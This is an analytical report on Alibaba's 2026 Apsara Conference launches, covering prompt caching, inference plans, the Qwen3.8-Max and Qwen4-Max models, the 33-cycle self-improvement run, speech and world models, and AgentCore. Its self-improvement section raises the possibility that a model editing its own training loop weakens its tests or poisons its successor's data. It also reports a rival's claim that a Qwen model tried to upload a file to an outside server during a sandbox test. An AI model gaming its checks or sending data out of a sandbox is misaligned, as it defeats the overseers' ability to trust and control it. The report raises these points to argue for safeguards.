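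### Why agents send the same text again and again

A model has no memory between calls, so at every step the harness sends it the instructions, the list of tools and everything that has happened so far.

Suppose the agent rebooking the passenger's flight starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and fare rules. Each step adds 1,000 tokens for the model's action and the airline's reply, and the job takes 30 calls to the model. The last prompt contains 39,000 tokens, but the 30 prompts together contain 735,000. About 95% of that total is text the model has already processed in an earlier call.

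**Prompt caching** avoids most of the repeated work. The service keeps the key-value cache of a prompt it has processed. When the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the service loads that cache and processes only the new part. The match has to start at the first token because the cached results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If a harness puts the current time at the top of every prompt, the service can't reuse the cache when the time changes, but moving the time to the end fixes this.

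Providers usually charge less for cached tokens. The table shows the price of the 30 calls at several possible discounts, where one unit is the normal price of a thousand input tokens.

| Price of a cached token | Cost of all input | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Same as normal | 735 units | None |
| 20% of normal | 178 units | 76% |
| 10% of normal | 109 units | 85% |
| Free | 39 units | 95% |

Alibaba advertises savings of "up to" 95%, according to IT168's *阿里千问AI平台全面升级模型服务、Agent服务、AI应用* (2026). In this example, a buyer would save that much only if cached tokens were free. Longer jobs with more repetition could get closer to 95%, or the figure may refer only to the price of cached tokens. Caching doesn't reduce the charge for output, and some providers charge extra to store a prompt.

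Alibaba's KVCacheStore holds these caches outside the accelerators, in a layer between the computer's own memory and remote shared storage. IT168 reports that it can deliver 40 gigabytes per second to each computing node. At that rate, the 20-gigabyte cache of an agent with 200,000 tokens of context would load in half a second. This could help when the airline replies after forty minutes, if the service has kept the cache that long.

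In July, an Alibaba manager said that KVCacheStore had raised the cache hit rate (the share of lookups that find a stored result) by "up to" 20% in customer trials, 赵 reported. By September, Alibaba was claiming "more than" 20%. The product may have improved in those two months, but Alibaba has published neither the starting rate nor the workload for either figure. The starting rate matters a lot because going from 50% to 60% eliminates a fifth of the misses, while going from 90% to 95% eliminates half.

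### Starting models and answering sooner

To serve more users, a provider has to start more copies of a model, which involves finding free machines, loading the software and weights, and preparing the chips. Alibaba says that scheduling tools called FlashBoot and UniScheduler have cut the startup time from 1,200 seconds (20 minutes) to 70 seconds. When demand suddenly rises, users might then spend less time queuing, and the provider can keep fewer idle copies in reserve.

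This figure comes with a baseline but not the size of the model, which greatly affects loading time. Loading 2.4 terabytes of weights in 70 seconds requires at least 34 gigabytes per second, which many machines could easily reach together. The 94% reduction is also close to the "up to 90%" that Alibaba claimed in July for its container-based inference. I expect smaller models to start even faster.

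The platform can also start 10,000 pods (the small groups of containers in which cloud software runs) within a minute. Alibaba Cloud was already advertising a higher rate for its container service in 2025, 15,000 a minute per region, though pods that run large models are probably harder to start than ordinary ones.

Alibaba also reports a 38% cut in the delay before the first token of an answer. The model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything, so long prompts usually mean long delays. An agent faces this delay at every step. If it waits two seconds on each of 30 calls, a 38% cut saves about 23 seconds over the whole job. But Alibaba doesn't give the original delay or the prompt length, and an agent whose prompts are mostly in the cache may already wait much less than two seconds.

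### Which plan suits which buyer

According to IT168, the Qwen AI platform sells the same models in several ways. The last column is a judgement based on each plan's terms.

| Plan | What the buyer gets | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Pay as you go | Charges according to use | Trials and irregular workloads |
| Fast mode | Output 1.5 to 2 times as fast | Agents with a user waiting |
| Reserved throughput (PTU) | Capacity set aside in advance, with a new eight-hour overnight option | Steady or scheduled work |
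| Dedicated throughput (DTU) | Exclusive capacity, with custom models and performance | Large companies, banks and government bodies |
| Token Plan | One subscription for Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and other models | Individual developers and small teams |

A developer turns on fast mode by changing the model's name in the request. If the rebooking agent makes 30 calls and writes 500 tokens per call at 50 tokens per second, it spends 300 seconds writing. Fast mode would cut that to between 150 and 200 seconds. It wouldn't shorten the forty minutes at the airline's service desk, so a company should first find out where its agent's time goes. Alibaba doesn't say which models the speed multiple applies to or what their normal speeds are.

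Customers who reserve throughput have to predict how much they will use. If a reservation costs 60% of what the same capacity would cost by the token, it saves money only when the customer uses more than 60% of it. The overnight option makes that threshold easier to reach for a company that checks invoices or summarises the day's customer calls at night. Dedicated throughput gives one customer its own capacity, which matters most to organisations that need their own version of a model or very predictable response times.

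Scarce capacity is another reason to reserve. Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centres, said in August that almost no card was idle, according to 每经网's *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (2026). A customer without a reservation may find capacity short when it needs more.

The Token Plan works with coding tools such as Cursor and Codex, and subscribers can use their allowance in the Qwen app and Qwen Office. The plan is convenient for developers who switch between models, but less so for companies that need guaranteed capacity for their own customers.

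For production use, Alibaba promises 99.9% availability and a peak on the order of a billion tokens per minute for one customer. That peak would cover the input for about 1,360 of the 30-call rebookings per minute, far more than most companies need. However, 99.9% availability still allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If failures were spread evenly over all calls, about 3% of these rebookings would include at least one failed call, so even customers with ample capacity need a harness that can retry a call without buying the ticket twice.

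## The Qwen language models and the self-improvement run

At the time of the Apsara Conference, Alibaba's best language model was Qwen3.8-Max, which had gone on sale on 2 August 2026. Alibaba says the model spent a month running experiments on its own training and raised its score on a widely used index from 40 to 45. The company calls this recursive self-improvement. Qwen4-Max replaced Qwen3.8-Max as the flagship in November.

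### Qwen3.8-Max

Qwen3.8-Max is a **mixture-of-experts** model. Most of its parameters belong to many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of these experts to process each token. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion, about 4%, for each token, according to the technology site The Decoder.

Alibaba released the model's weights in August, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this a change of strategy. Since the Max line began in January 2025, Alibaba had sold access to its best models and given away only smaller ones, while Moonshot AI and Z.ai competed for the lead in open models. The free version handles only text, and companies with more than $50 million in revenue need a separate licence for some uses.

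At launch the model scored 56 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, that was ten points above Qwen3.7-Max and one point below Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was 25% cheaper to run. *MobilePA-Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the Qwen model about five points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of planning tasks for phones.

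Part of the improvement over Qwen3.7-Max came from working longer. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, the new model took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for the old one. Its input grew 15-fold, much more than the number of steps, because the test resends the whole conversation at every step. A company that switched to the new model could therefore get better work but pay much more for it.

### Qwen4-Max and its planned successors

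In September, Alibaba Cloud said that Qwen 4 was in training and that the Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. Alibaba opened a limited preview of the first Qwen 4 model, Qwen4-Max, eight weeks later on 11 November and general access on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 still have no release date.

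Qwen4-Max is no larger than its predecessor in the usual sense. It has the same 2.4 trillion parameters in its main network and uses fewer of them per token, 71 billion. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of Alibaba's launch post, describes three changes to the design:

- **Attention**, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, now works in two ways. Three layers in every four compress the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, as in Qwen3.8-Max. The fourth used to look back over everything, and now selects only the blocks of text that seem relevant.
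- **Residual connections**, which carry information past a layer without changing it, now have four parallel paths. Each layer has adjustable gates that control what it reads from them and writes to them.
- **N-gram embeddings** add 328 billion parameters in a lookup table for short sequences of tokens. Looking up an entry takes very little arithmetic, so the table adds capacity at low cost.

Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed and promised to release smaller Qwen 4 models later. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, 25% less than Qwen3.8-Max.

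杨 (2026) reports in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* that the new model scored 52.69 on Work360, Alibaba's own test of professional tasks, compared with 47.74 for the old one. The average cost of a task fell 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67. The model used 24% to 35% fewer tokens for the same performance, which together with the lower price would save 43% to 51%. Most of the remaining saving probably comes from cached input, whose price Alibaba cut by 70%.

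Results on other tests are mixed. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) repeats Alibaba's statement that Qwen4-Max beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. But Qwen4-Max came first in only four of the 16 benchmarks in the launch post. It beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding test DeepSWE by 75.7 to 74.2. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent does technical work by typing commands, compared with 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1.

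### What more parameters buy

Extra parameters give a model more room to store facts and patterns, but the benefit shrinks as models grow, and other improvements can matter more. In August, a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. The programmer Willison (2026) called the result astonishing in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Qwen3.8-Max, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters, had a score of 58 by then.

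Qwen4-Max also improved without a larger main network. Before post-training, it predicted text better than Qwen3.8-Max in all four areas Alibaba tested (knowledge, code, question answering and science). Its bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, was 5% to 13% lower. The 328-billion-parameter lookup table and better training data may have contributed, but Alibaba hasn't published enough to separate their effects.

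A larger model needs more memory, but the amount of arithmetic depends mainly on how many parameters are active for each token. Each active parameter takes roughly two operations per token, so Qwen4-Max needs about 142 billion operations per token. With the same active share of about 3%, a model with 10 trillion parameters would use 296 billion per token and need about four times as much arithmetic to write the same answer.

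The computing needed for training can rise even faster. A common rule of thumb is to increase the amount of training text in proportion to the model's size. A model 4.2 times as large would then need 4.2 times as much computing per token and 4.2 times as many tokens, or about 17 times as much computing in total. Alibaba could avoid some of this increase by activating a smaller share of the parameters, as it did with Qwen4-Max.

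### What happened in the 33 cycles

Alibaba's announcement of the self-improvement run is very short. It says that Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 cycles in a month of "fully automated runs", which covered pipeline design, data validation, repeated experiments and error diagnosis. The improvements came from optimising training and from post-training techniques. Alibaba hasn't published the record of a cycle, but in ordinary AI research these steps fit together roughly as follows:

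1. **Design a pipeline.** Suppose the model often declares a program finished without running it. The researcher (here, also the model) chooses programming tasks that expose this habit, a rule for scoring them and the settings for reinforcement learning.
2. **Check the data.** Some tasks will have faulty tests. If a test passes an empty file, for example, training on it rewards the model for doing nothing. The researcher also has to remove tasks that duplicate questions from the benchmarks used later.
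3. **Run the experiment.** The software trains a copy of the model on the new tasks, then compares it with the previous version on tasks that neither has seen.
4. **Diagnose the errors.** If the score doesn't rise, the idea may be wrong, or there may be a bug in the training code. The researcher reads failed attempts to find out which, and the answer determines what to try next.

A language model can do all of this by writing code and reading the results. Alibaba had already reported that Qwen3.8-Max had worked unsupervised on long jobs. In one, the model spent 16 days building an agent framework called oh-my-cli, which Alibaba published on GitHub. In another, it reproduced a research paper and improved on its results, according to The Decoder.

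Thirty-three cycles in a month averages one every 22 hours. Full post-training of a Qwen model took five days on Alibaba's upgraded training platform, so 33 such jobs in a row would take more than five months. Most cycles must therefore have been smaller experiments, unless Alibaba ran many jobs at once or used far more chips.

### What the score of 45 means

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of scores on several tests. Artificial Analysis changes the tests often, and Alibaba doesn't say which version of the index it used. It was most likely version 4.3, introduced on 7 September, on which Artificial Analysis scored the open version of Qwen3.8-Max at 40. The model's earlier score of 56 came from an easier version of the index.

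In version 4.3, tests of agents make up 30% of the score, general knowledge and document reading 30%, coding 20% and scientific reasoning 20%. The agent tests include long office projects and AutomationBench, in which a model operates simulated business software. A model that completes nine of the ten objectives in an AutomationBench task normally scores 90%, but it scores zero if it also breaks a rule, such as emailing a customer it was told not to contact.

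Alibaba's figure of 45 would rank as follows among the scores that Artificial Analysis published with that version:

| Model | Score on version 4.3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 |
| Qwen3.8-Max after the run (reported by Alibaba) | 45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, open version | 40 |
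| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 36 |

The run narrowed the 13-point gap to the leaders by 5 points, a substantial gain for one month. One more solved task on Terminal-Bench adds only about 0.15 points to the index, so one or two lucky answers can't explain the gain.

Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model designs, notes that training data, reasoning settings, tools and extra computing at test time can all affect the index. Alibaba doesn't say whether the updated model used more tokens per task. If it did, some of the five-point gain may have come from the extra tokens, as in the step from Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max.

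The updated model may be Qwen3.8-Max-0902, which Alibaba released in early September after further post-training for coding and office work, according to TechNode. The timing fits, but Alibaba hasn't confirmed that they are the same model. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 scores 34 on the index's current version 5, which has harder tests, compared with a median of 44 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*. It is also slow, taking 43 minutes per task against a median of 12.

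### The chip-design experiment

Alibaba reported a second experiment, in which Qwen3.8-Max worked for more than 60 hours on bus modules, the circuits that carry data between parts of a chip. It made over 10,000 calls to electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the programs engineers use to lay out and check circuits. Alibaba says the resulting modules take up 42% less area with no loss of performance and are "production-grade".

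This work suits an automated loop because EDA tools can calculate a circuit's area and speed within minutes and check whether a smaller circuit still behaves like the original. The model can therefore try thousands of variants and keep the best. Smaller modules are also valuable because they allow more chips to fit on each silicon wafer.

Alibaba doesn't give the starting point for the 42% saving. The saving would be impressive if T-Head's engineers had already optimised the modules, but much less so if the starting point was the model's own first draft. It also applies only to these modules, so if they took up 5% of a chip, the whole chip would shrink by about 2%. Alibaba doesn't mention power consumption or say that any chip will use the design.

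Alibaba calls this self-improvement too, although the improvement was to a circuit. The model would benefit only indirectly, if the circuit were used in a chip that later trained or ran Qwen models.

### How recursive the run was

Recursive self-improvement is an old idea in AI. A system that improves itself also becomes better at making improvements, so each gain can come sooner or be larger than the last. A model that improves its own training recipe has taken the first step, but the process compounds only if the improved model takes over the research and does it better.

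Alibaba's two published scores can't distinguish these cases. The table shows three imaginary runs that all go from 40 to 45 in 33 cycles.

| How the gains change | Gain in the first cycle | Gain in the 33rd cycle | Total gain from the next 33 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is 10% smaller than the last | 0.52 points | 0.02 points | 0.15 points |
| All are equal | 0.15 points | 0.15 points | 5 points |
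| Each is 5% larger than the last | 0.06 points | 0.30 points | 25 points |

The first pattern is common when engineers tune a system, because they find the easy improvements early. Only the last pattern shows the acceleration that makes recursive self-improvement a serious prospect, and even there the gains could grow for other reasons, such as extra chips. It would help a lot if Alibaba published the score after every cycle and said whether the original Qwen3.8-Max ran all 33 cycles or its improved versions ran the later ones.

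Making the model better at research also doesn't necessarily make the loop much faster. Suppose the model spends 2 hours of each 22-hour cycle planning and writing code, and training and testing on the chips take the other 20. Doubling the model's speed at planning and coding would shorten the cycle by only one hour. The model could still gain more by choosing better experiments, but it would have to wait for the results.

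On the evidence so far, "automated post-training research" describes the run better than "recursive self-improvement". Alibaba's qualifier, "driven by empirical feedback", fits the narrower term. The run changed how Alibaba trained an existing model, and Alibaba doesn't say that the run redesigned the model's architecture or repeated its pre-training.

### What Alibaba left out

The biggest omission is a comparison with engineers using the same chips, who might have gained five points or more in the same month. Qwen3.8-Max came out 74 days after Qwen3.7-Max and scored ten points higher, a pace of about four points a month. Those points came from an easier version of the index and probably took much more computing, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the automated run wasn't dramatically faster than Alibaba's normal development.

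A good experiment would give the same amount of computing to a human team, to a program that tries random training settings, and to a continuation of the existing training. If continuing the existing training also reached 45, the model's research would have added nothing. Alibaba does not report any such controls or how much computing it used.

It is also unclear how much people helped. Engineers presumably set the goal, built the tools and supplied the chips. "Fully automated" could mean that nobody intervened for a month, or that each run was automatic but staff restarted failed jobs and chose which results to keep. Alibaba doesn't say whether it made other month-long attempts that failed.

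The cycles may also have optimised the model for the index itself. Choosing the best of many versions by test score exaggerates progress even without cheating. If 33 versions were all exactly as good as the original, and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would on average be about two points above the original's true level. A fresh test of the chosen version would remove this error.

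In version 4.3 of the index, tests with private questions or answers, which are harder to train on directly, carried 45% of the weight. The other 55% was public, so a model could gain the full five points by improving nine points on the public tests and none on the private ones. Separate scores for the two groups would show whether this happened, but Alibaba has given only the total.

The result is still worth taking seriously because Alibaba's starting score matches one that Artificial Analysis published independently, and the gain is probably too large to be noise. The model's earlier projects also make it believable that it did a month of useful work unsupervised. Even if the model only matched human engineers, a company that can run such loops in parallel could test many more ideas without hiring more people. Outside researchers can download the original Qwen3.8-Max and attempt a similar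 run, but they would need a large cluster to train it.

Alibaba also hasn't said whether the model could change its own tests during the self-improvement loop, what network access it had, or who reviewed the new recipe before training. When the company launched Qwen4-Max, it said that it had removed training data aimed at improving cyberattack skills and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Stan. These measures limit the harm that users can do with the finished model, but a model that edits training code for a month raises different problems. For example, it could increase its score by weakening the test, or choose data that trains its successor to behave badly.

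Stan also reports an October claim by Cohere, a rival AI company, that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller open model in the same family, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandbox test. The reported incident is a good reason to cut off outside network access during a self-improvement run and keep a complete log of the model's actions, though it doesn't show that anything similar happened in the 33 cycles.

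## Speech, translation, image and world models

At Apsara, Alibaba also launched a simultaneous interpreter, a family of audio models, and a platform for ranking world models, which simulate an environment that a person or robot can act in. It promised a new image generator for later in the year.

### Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate

Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate translates speech into another language while the speaker is still talking. Alibaba Cloud says its translations are more faithful, fluent and concise than before, but gives no price, list of languages or instructions for getting access. The earlier LiveTranslate service is better documented. It accepts live video as well as sound, and uses lip movements, gestures and on-screen text to work out unclear words. Alibaba Cloud says it covers 60 languages, 29 with spoken output and the rest with text only.

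Interpreting is hard because languages put words in different orders. If an airline employee says in German, "Der Flug nach Chengdu wurde heute gestrichen" (literally "the flight to Chengdu was today cancelled"), an interpreter can't tell until the last word whether the flight was cancelled or, for example, postponed ("verschoben"). The interpreter can wait for the verb and fall behind, or guess it and risk telling passengers the wrong thing. Alibaba's first LiveTranslate model predicted units of meaning to reduce the wait. Alibaba Cloud called the result "lossless", which is an overstatement because any prediction can be wrong.

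Alibaba measures the delay with **length-adaptive average lagging** (LAAL), which compares each translated word with an ideal interpreter who keeps perfect pace with the speaker:

LAAL = (1/τ) × Σ [dᵢ − (i − 1) × T / max(L, R)], summed from i = 1 to τ

Here dᵢ is how much of the speech the model has received when it produces word i, and T is the length of the speech in seconds. L is the number of words in the model's translation, and R is the number in a human reference translation. The sum stops at τ, the first word the model produces after the speaker has finished, or at the last word if the model finishes sooner.

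Suppose the employee speaks at one word per second, and both translations are "The flight to Chengdu was cancelled today". Then T, L and R are all 7.

| English word | Ideal time | Model waits for the verb | Model guesses the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| flight | 1 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| to | 2 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Chengdu | 3 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| was | 4 s | 7 s | 6 s |
| cancelled | 5 s | 7 s | 6 s |
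| today | 6 s | 7 s | 6 s |
| **LAAL** | | **1.8 s** | **1.3 s** |

For the patient model, τ is 5, and the first five lags (2, 1, 2, 1 and 3 seconds) average 1.8 seconds. Guessing lowers the average to 1.3 seconds, and the score would be the same if the model had guessed "postponed" instead. A LAAL figure therefore means little without a measure of translation quality from the same test.

The "length-adaptive" part stops a model from improving its score by padding its translation. An older version of the measure used only the reference length. If a model stretched this sentence to ten words, the ideal time for the ninth word would be 8 seconds under the older measure, a second after the employee stopped talking, and the model would seem to be ahead of her. LAAL uses the length of the reference or the model's translation, whichever is longer, so the ideal time is 5.6 seconds.

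Alibaba says the new model reduces delay, measured by LAAL, by nearly 20%, from 2.8 to 2.3 seconds. That is a fair description, since the figures give a reduction of 17.9%, or about 15% to 21% allowing for rounding. The previous model made a smaller improvement, from roughly three seconds to 2.8, according to thedailypac's *Alibaba Qwen Team Introduces Qwen3.5-LiveTranslate-Flash* (2026), a repost on a small blog. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, advertised a three-second delay for its own interpreter in ByteDance Seed's *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 Released* (2025), though the two companies may measure delay differently.

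Alibaba names neither the test nor the languages behind its figure, and gives no quality score. The languages matter a lot because a model translating from Spanish into English rarely has to wait for a final verb. The figure may also leave out computing time, as some versions of LAAL do, and LAAL doesn't normally count the time spent playing the translation aloud. If the translated speech is longer than the original, listeners fall further behind with every sentence, so the more concise output could help them more than the half second.

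### The Qwen-Audio-3.1 family

Alibaba released five audio models on 23 September, the day after the keynote, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-3.1系列语音大模型，全线降价最高达95%* (2026).

| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (speech recognition) | Speech | Text | Subtitles, dictation, call records |
| ASR-Next | Any recording | Text covering speakers, emotions and other sounds | Searching and analysing recordings |
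| TTS (text-to-speech) | Text and directions | Speech | Assistants, announcements |
| TTS-Next | Script, timings and sample voices | Dialogue mixed with effects and background sound | Audiobooks, podcasts, films, games |
| Realtime | Live speech | Live speech | Voice assistants |

The recognition model handles 30 languages and 16 Chinese dialects, and produces its first character after about 160 milliseconds. On Alibaba's internal dialect test, its character error rate was 10.38%, or about ten wrong, missing or extra characters for every 100 in the correct transcript. A transcript with that many errors is good enough for finding the right recording, but somebody should check names and amounts before relying on them. The model can also remove hesitations and repetitions and reorganise what the speaker said. Office workers will probably like this, but courts and journalists need the original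 words.

ASR-Next can also answer questions about a recording, such as when a machine started making an odd noise. In Alibaba's tests of transcribing conversations by speaker, it came first on five of eight measures.

The synthesis model can keep the same voice across languages and follows directions about emotion and speed. The best independent evidence is for its predecessor, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus, which ranked first in Artificial Analysis's Speech Arena in July with an Elo score of 1237, as 智东西's *阿里甩出“配音”神器* (2026) reported. Elo scores come from people choosing between two clips without knowing which model made them, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The July ranking doesn't cover version 3.1, which may well be better.

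TTS-Next generates a scene's voices and sound effects together from a script. In a scene where two people argue during a storm, for example, the user can set when a door slams. A sound editor would normally record or generate each voice, find the rain and the slamming door, and line everything up, so TTS-Next should save podcasters a lot of work. It may be less convenient for film studios, which usually keep dialogue and effects on separate tracks so that they can replace the dialogue in foreign versions. Alibaba's release describes a blended soundtrack and doesn't mention separate tracks.

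A developer could build live conversation by connecting the recognition model to a language model and then to the synthesis model, but each stage adds delay, and a plain transcript loses the speaker's tone. Realtime offers spoken conversation as a single service. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, which Alibaba released on 30 November, adds "full-duplex" conversation, meaning that it can listen while it talks. If it is reading out flights to Chengdu and the passenger says "nothing before nine", it can change its answer before it finishes speaking. According to 第一财经's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live 正式发布* (2026), it can also carry out tasks during the call.

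Alibaba cut the price of recognition by 95%, Realtime by about 85% and synthesis by about 70%. The same budget now buys 20 times as much recognition but 3.3 times as much synthesis. A company that previously spent equally on recognition and synthesis would save about 82% overall, and most of its remaining bill would be for synthesis.

### Qwen-Image 3.1

Qwen-Image 3.1 creates and edits pictures for designers and online sellers. Alibaba didn't launch it at Apsara and said only that it would arrive later in 2026. Until then, developers can use Qwen-Image-3.0 through the model-hosting company Runware.

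The main new feature is "native" transparent backgrounds. An ordinary digital picture stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. A transparent one adds a fourth, called alpha, which runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). When a shop places the picture on a page, its software calculates each colour as:

displayed colour = alpha × picture colour + (1 − alpha) × page colour

A seller can make one picture of a scarf and use it on a white product page, a red holiday banner and a dark app screen.

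Without this feature, the seller has to generate the scarf on a white background and remove the white afterwards. This causes problems at the edges, where a pixel may be half wool and half background. If the wool has a red value of 100 and the background 255, the half-covered pixel comes out at about 178. If the removal tool treats that pixel as solid, the scarf gets a pale outline on a dark page. To do better, the tool has to work out four unknowns (three colours and alpha) from three numbers, so it can only estimate them. Hair, lace and glass are especially hard. A model that produces alpha itself can avoid the problem, though Alibaba hasn't published a test of how well this one does it.

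To keep transparency, sellers also have to save the result as a PNG or WebP file. Runware's *Qwen-Image-3.0* documentation lists JPG as the default format, and JPG files can't store transparency.

Alibaba says the model cuts design work "from hours to seconds", which is plausible for a first draft of a banner. If the image shows the product itself, such as a scarf, someone still has to check that the generated colour and pattern match the real item, so a photograph is often the safer starting point.

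### World models

A **world model** predicts what will happen next in an environment from its current state and an action. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), by the PAN Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes such models as internal simulators that help agents understand, anticipate and act. An ordinary video generator can show a cup falling off a table, but a world model should also show what happens if a robot pushes the cup more gently or from the other side. A robot could then test an action in simulation before trying it on the real cup.

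Alibaba already sells a world model called HappyOyster. 第一财经's *阿里云百炼正式上线HappyOyster 1.0* (2026) reported in July that the model turns a sentence or picture into a digital world that users can explore and direct. It was in limited testing at the time.

Such models are hard to compare because a video can look beautiful and still get the physics wrong. At an industry forum in July, the AI researcher Tao Dacheng proposed three levels of ability, according to 虎嗅's *世界模型六小龙论坛* (2026). A model at the first level produces coherent pictures, one at the second gets cause and effect right, and one at the third makes predictions that a robot can successfully act on.

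Alibaba Token Hub has a framework with six levels, which it developed with academic and industry partners. With them it also launched Happyworld Arena, a platform that compares models in three areas:

- **Video generation**, where tests commonly check whether objects keep their shape and move believably.
- **Embodied AI**, meaning AI that controls a robot or other physical machine. A useful test here is whether the model's predictions help the machine complete a task.
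- **Spatial reconstruction**, in which a model builds a three-dimensional scene from pictures. Testers can hold back one photograph and check whether the model correctly predicts the view from that spot.

These are common ways of testing each ability, and Happyworld Arena may use others. Alibaba's announcement describes the platform in one sentence and links to a site called SkyEval. It doesn't define the six levels, name the partners, or identify who runs the site and judges the entries. "Arena" often means that people vote between two results, as in the Speech Arena. Voting works well for comparing voices, but people watching a short clip may miss physical errors, such as a robot's hand passing through a cup.

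Alibaba has a conflict of interest because it sells world models and helped set up the ranking. The choice of tests can decide who wins, so Alibaba could benefit without falsifying any scores. A ranking by Meituan LongCat, the AI team of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, shows how easily this can happen. Its top four models were within a point of each other on the average of five scores, one of which measured how well a model responds to a user's actions. The last two columns recalculate the average with a different weight for that score.

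| Model | Maker | Published average | Interaction counted twice | Interaction left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | Kling AI | 79.2 | 77.7 | 81.5 |
| LingBot-World | Ant Group | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| Wan 2.7 | Alibaba | 78.5 | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| HY-World 1.5 | Tencent | 78.4 | 80.0 | 76.2 |

Alibaba's model ranks last of the four if interaction is given double weight, and first if interaction is left out. Either weighting would be easy to defend. Meituan's own results suggest that interaction deserves a lot of weight, because accuracy in moving through a scene fell by 21 points between a user's first and fourth instructions.

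Other companies have the same conflict. In November, Baidu released a world model together with five criteria for a good one, including cause and effect and response to outside actions. *世界模型变天了* (钛媒体, 2026) pointed out that only Baidu's own data supports the claim that its model meets them.

A company can reduce the problem by publishing its method. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and several universities did some of this with a separate benchmark, which uses 1,000 videos to test physics, geometry and interaction. *WorldOlympiad*, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, reports a rank correlation of 0.95 with human judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If that figure compares rankings of the eight systems tested, it is about what would result if two pairs of neighbouring systems swapped places. Agreement with human judgements is still an imperfect check on physics, for the same reason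 that votes are.

For now, buyers are better off with a ranking from an organisation that doesn't sell the models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, released a ranking of 16 world models on 24 November. Kling 4.0 came first with 53.32 points. Closed models averaged 48.7 and open ones 30.3, and the academy found weaknesses in spatial reasoning, physics, and cause and effect. A company choosing a model for a robot should still test it on that robot, since 钛媒体 notes that the industry has no agreed pass mark.

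## AgentCore, the platform that runs and governs company agents

According to 阿里云云原生, Alibaba Cloud intends AgentCore for a company's central AI team, the engineers who provide AI tools to all the other departments.

A company usually has a mixture of agents. Its programmers may use another company's coding agent, while the sales department has built its own and purchasing pays for one as an online service. Alibaba wants AgentCore to put them all under one set of rules. At launch it supported agents written with toolkits such as LangChain and Google's ADK, open-source agents such as OpenClaw, and commercial products including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's own Qoder. Alibaba says this covers 100% of mainstream agents, by its own definition of mainstream.

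AgentCore's control probably varies a lot from agent to agent. If Claude Code runs on a programmer's laptop, AgentCore can check its requests to company systems, as long as they pass through AgentCore. Pausing that agent or restoring its half-finished work would be much harder than it would be for an agent on Alibaba's servers. A buyer should ask which controls apply to each agent on the list.

AgentCore also overlaps with older Alibaba products. In May, Alibaba Cloud (2026) presented AgentRun for building agents, AgentTeams for coordinating them, and AgentLoop for monitoring and improving them. AgentCore does all three jobs, and Alibaba hasn't said which of the older products it replaces. AgentLoop is still in use under its own name.

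### One task from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to check its supplier invoices every month. For each invoice, the agent has to find the matching order and delivery note, compare the amounts, ask the supplier about any difference and prepare a payment. The job takes several days, mostly because suppliers are slow to reply.

The central team first registers the agent and gives it its own identity through a service called Agent Identity. The agent can then read orders and invoices without access to the payroll records that a finance manager can open. AgentCore also applies what Alibaba calls joint authorisation, which probably means that both the agent and the person it works for need permission for an action.

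Alibaba uses a similar arrangement for "Patrick", an agent that imitates Liu Weiguang, the head of its public-cloud business. Patrick learned from Liu's speeches and meeting records, and it reminds his staff about unfinished work. If it used Liu's account, any employee could ask it about documents that only Liu may read. 钛媒体's *Agent进入企业核心业务，模型之外还有多少难题？* reports that Patrick therefore has its own staff number, checks who is talking to it, and applies that person's permissions to every later step.

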